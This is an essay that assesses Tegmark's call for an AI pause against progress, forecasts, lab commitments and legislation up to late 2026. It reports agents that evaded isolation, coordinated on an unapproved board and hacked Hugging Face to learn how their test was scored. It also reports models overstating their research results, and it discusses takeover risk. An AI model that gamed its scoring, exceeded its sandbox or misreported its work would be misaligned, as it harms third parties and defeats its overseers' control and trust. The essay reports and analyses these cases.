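Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the three-party version of Turing's test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at once for five minutes, then picked the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it in 73% of its games, more often than they picked the actual people. GPT-4o, a direct successor of GPT-4, had no such role and was picked in 21%, slightly less often than a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Bengio was right within two years, but the importance of the slang suggests that the test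 measures manner as much as intelligence.

Mathematics gives far better evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, using up to 10,000 AI agents working together. That autumn, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Tegmark had invited sceptics to predict publicly which tasks AI would never do, and anyone who had named either problem would have been wrong.

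The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doesn't think such results bring AGI close. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he distinguishes improving parts of a system under human direction from a process that keeps improving itself without outside help. He points out that biologists can make many components of a living cell but still can't assemble a cell that lives. He also asks what measure of success a machine could have optimised to discover calculus or general relativity. This is a fair challenge to the idea that AI will soon do all of science, but it weakens Good's argument less, because a machine doesn't need an idea on the scale of relativity to make the next model cheaper to train.

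Two groups have measured how well AI does the research that an intelligence explosion would require. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It was about an hour in March 2025. On METR's original plot it doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added tasks that take people far longer and found some abilities still growing exponentially. The gains are clearest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff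 found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

The research group Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had no prior exposure to that method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. The models also overstated their results. The test covered only one method, and newer models with prior exposure to it did better but did not fully solve the task.

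Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch AI judged them by the standards it expects of human work. In October 2026 the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

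Current models don't fully meet Tegmark's definition of AGI. His phrase "most intellectual tasks" is vague, so whether they meet that part depends on the standard. They beat an ordinary person on a great many tasks but, according to Epoch AI's results, don't match a competent professional doing a whole job. The clause about AI development is clearer, and it is the one Good's argument depends on. Models fall short of it because, although they now do much of the programming and can tune a system towards a given target, they don't yet reliably choose a research question, invent a method and judge the result.

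AI can speed up research well before it can take over all of it. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on unusually deep access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's own contribution and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. This is the first serious evidence that Good's feedback loop is running. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

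Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether *k* is below 2, and one doubling of speed is too little data to settle that.

### What forecasters expect now

Forecasts for AGI now differ by more than twenty years, partly because people define it differently. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. By the report's own scoring, two of its ten predictions for the previous year came fully true. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and practised forecasters gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical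 work, for at most five times the cost of a person. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the year's biggest mathematical results. In 2026, Metaculus users gave a median of November 2030 for a system that must pass tests that include assembling a model car.

By the summer of 2025, Tegmark had shortened his estimate to 2027. "We're two years away from something we could lose control over," he said in an interview quoted in *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025).

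At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The main speaker was Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

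Christiano's reasons are close to Good's. The surge in mathematics made him ask what would happen if machine learning surged too. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he acknowledged machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but saw no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years.

On a podcast a few days later, he put the odds of getting superintelligence in the next year at roughly one in three, assuming no slowdown by the industry, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

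## The call for a pause and what the labs and governments did

Christiano's one-in-three estimate assumes that the industry doesn't slow down. Tegmark called for a slowdown in April 2023, and the heads of the largest AI companies now say they want one too, but none of those companies stopped training more powerful models in the years between.

### Why Tegmark wants everyone to stop at once

Tegmark sees a pause as a way to let safety standards catch up with the technology. That September, he told TIME that over the previous five years AI's power had grown even faster than he expected, and that regulation had moved even more slowly.

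Tegmark doesn't blame the people who run the labs, and he credits them with the best intentions. But "no player can pause alone," he writes, because a company that stopped by itself would lose ground to its competitors and hardly lower the risk, since they would carry on. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, later took a similar view. According to Quartz, he argued in a 2026 essay that the prize is so large that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down.

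The objection Tegmark heard most was that China would use a pause to get ahead. He answers that six months wouldn't decide the contest, and that it is a "suicide race" anyway, because humans lose to the machine no matter who finishes first.

Whether China could catch up during a six-month pause depends on the size of the American lead. In spring 2023 no Chinese company had released a model as good as GPT-4, so Tegmark could reasonably dismiss the worry. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind the best American ones, and a six-month halt by American companies alone could erase their lead.

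The "suicide race" depends on how likely the builder is to keep control. Suppose a government values having its own controlled superintelligence at 1, a rival's controlled superintelligence at 0.2, a world where nobody builds one at 0.7, and loss of control at 0. (These numbers are invented.) Whoever builds it keeps control with probability *p*, and two racers are equally likely to finish first:

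| | The rival races | The rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| The government races | 0.6*p* | *p* |
| The government stops | 0.2*p* | 0.7 |

If one side races, the other does better by racing too at any *p* above zero, which is Tegmark's point about pausing alone. But even if control were certain, both sides would do better if both stopped, because each would get 0.7 instead of 0.6. If *p* is above 0.7, each side gains by cheating on an agreement to stop. If *p* is below 0.7, each side prefers to stop as long as it is sure the other has stopped, so the remaining problem is verifying that. Tegmark thinks *p* is low. People who insist on beating China usually think it is high, though they rarely say so.

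Protesters who marched from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's wanted each chief executive to promise a pause if every other major lab credibly did the same, a demand that fits a low *p*.

### Objections to a pause

Mathias Sundin looked back on the letter in Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition*, with the reminder that imagining something terrible doesn't mean it will happen. That is true, but Tegmark also relies on a survey and an argument about competence. A year without disaster is also weak evidence against the risk. If the risk of extinction were 10% spread evenly over thirty years, it would be about 0.35% a year, so a first year without extinction would be almost certain even if the risk were real.

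A pause would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even on the generous assumption that safe advanced AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half the world's total, a six-month delay would lead to 15 million more deaths, or about 0.2% of the people now alive. A pause would therefore save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points. That is a small reduction for anyone who accepts a 10% risk, but a pause would achieve it only if researchers achieved something in the six months that they wouldn't have achieved anyway. Tegmark gives no reason to think six months is the right length.

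Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes pauses with no preset length. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They resume when the model or its safeguards meet a set standard. This ties the pause to evidence of danger, but it relies on the tests catching the danger in time.

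Limits on AI are easier to enforce than limits on most software, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computing, so a fixed computing threshold allows stronger models every year. Supporters of an international halt also concede that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

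Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first, and believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. The complaint is fair, since Amodei's case against a pause needs a high *p* and he gives little evidence for one.

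### The four precautions

Tegmark lists four things that, according to conventional wisdom, people should not do with powerful AI, and says the industry had already done all of them. By late 2026 the industry had gone much further with three and partly reversed the other.

Tegmark warned against teaching AI to code because he feared that an AI able to program could improve itself. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic suggests that Tegmark's fear was reasonable.

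**"Don't connect it to the internet."** OpenAI now sells personal agents called Dots, which browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. On 2 December it opened them to anyone paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026).

Tegmark's list of things not to do with powerful AI includes giving it a public API, an interface that lets other people's programs use a model. Companies routinely offer such access but now restrict some of it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields must apply for Mythos.

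**Don't start an arms race.** Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025.

Tegmark concludes that the industry can't regulate itself. The list is weak evidence for this, because the companies never agreed to follow it and doing so would have ruled out most of their products. A better test is how a company responds when its own staff see a danger. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

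### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had been training models with access to the board for months and noticed only after the break-in.

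The agents' attack on Hugging Face supports a part of the essay that was theoretical in 2023. Nobody told the agents to attack. They did it because information about the scoring would help them score well, which is the pattern Tegmark expects from a system with almost any open-ended goal. The measures meant to isolate the agents failed, and so did the monitoring meant to catch that failure.

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction. The agents were taking a hacking test, so they were already looking for weaknesses in computer systems, and METR's account of their motive doesn't involve self-preservation or a wish to escape human control. People also discovered the break-in and could investigate it, though that helps only if developers act on what they learn. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, it would be an obvious reason to pause.

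### From silence to alarm

Tegmark complained in 2023 that politicians, journalists and most AI researchers hardly mentioned superintelligence. He cited a statement by current and former presidents of the largest AI society, which listed many risks but not superintelligence. He thought companies feared regulation and researchers feared for their funding.

Company leaders broke their silence five weeks later, in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom Tegmark had just named as not having agreed to the pause. Signing committed them to little, because the statement doesn't specify any action.

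The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, but the heads of the leading labs did not.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In September, a researcher at Anthropic warned of possible human extinction, and prominent figures in the field backed the warning. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly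 "in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis publicly agreed within nine hours. Berkowitz describes Musk as a newcomer to such calls, but Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023 and still launched his own AI company within months.

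By the end of that month, President Trump had ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in its usage. Anthropic, preparing to sell shares, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Tegmark's charge of silence no longer holds. Some people still deny the danger, including Trump, who dismisses the warnings about extinction, but most of the public takes those warnings seriously.

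A Politico poll of 2,064 American adults found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, including 17% who called it "almost certain". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. Support for a pause was 58% among Kamala Harris voters and 44% among Trump voters. The polling began the day after Amodei's call, so it may have measured alarm at its peak. The pause option also included a reason for pausing, that AI is already "good enough".

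Other polls that autumn found broad worry but less support for stopping development entirely. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of respondents held that view in a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, though people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others. Amodei's position is closer to public opinion than a general halt is.

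### Promises and law

Critics of the September call disagreed about what was wrong with it. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he would take the call as a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect the companies from competitors. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the employees' letter, had already answered that charge in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, saying that he knew some of the other signers and believed they were sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei might be sincere too, but pointed out that his company was winning the race, and didn't think the industry should police itself.

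Sacks's test doesn't account for the fact that no company can safely pause alone. If the companies slow down together, they risk breaking competition law, as Alaga and Schuett had foreseen. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The remaining option is legislation, which Sacks considers regulatory capture.

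Governments have acted on AI since 2023, but very few of their measures concern the speed of its development. An executive order by President Biden required companies to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A 2025 California law makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026.

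On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document providing for outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The administration has more influence than the accord suggests. It already approves new models in practice, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), and a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

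In November Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to hold back risky training. Under the speed limit, a company might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Three such waits would total at least Tegmark's six months, though other work could continue during them. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

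By early December members of Congress had proposed three serious bills, which Hashim and colleagues compare:

| Bill | Who would test models | Power over releases | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release | None |
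| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government could block models that are unacceptably dangerous | Regulator could cap the growth of capabilities or of the resources behind them |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Tegmark asked for, and it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Most of it would take effect 18 months after passage. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they would grow more than twentyfold in that time. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any law must survive a presidential veto, and argues for lighter rules.

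### Whether any lab has slowed down

Amodei's September plan had three steps, which were outside evaluation, cooperation among democracies, and coordination with China. Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that only the step on outside evaluators committed Amodei's own company to anything. Anthropic has kept that promise, and METR staff now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI has also made agreements with outside assessors. On coordination with China, the White House has at least set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting incidents.

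Evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast, but having them there doesn't slow it down. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei's call. Release dates are an imperfect measure of a lab's pace, because companies run stronger models internally than they sell. A lab could slow its research and still release models it had already finished. METR looked inside Anthropic for its October assessment, but that was too soon after the call to rule out a later slowdown. Still, no leading lab has publicly shown that it slowed or skipped training a model because of its leaders' September promises.
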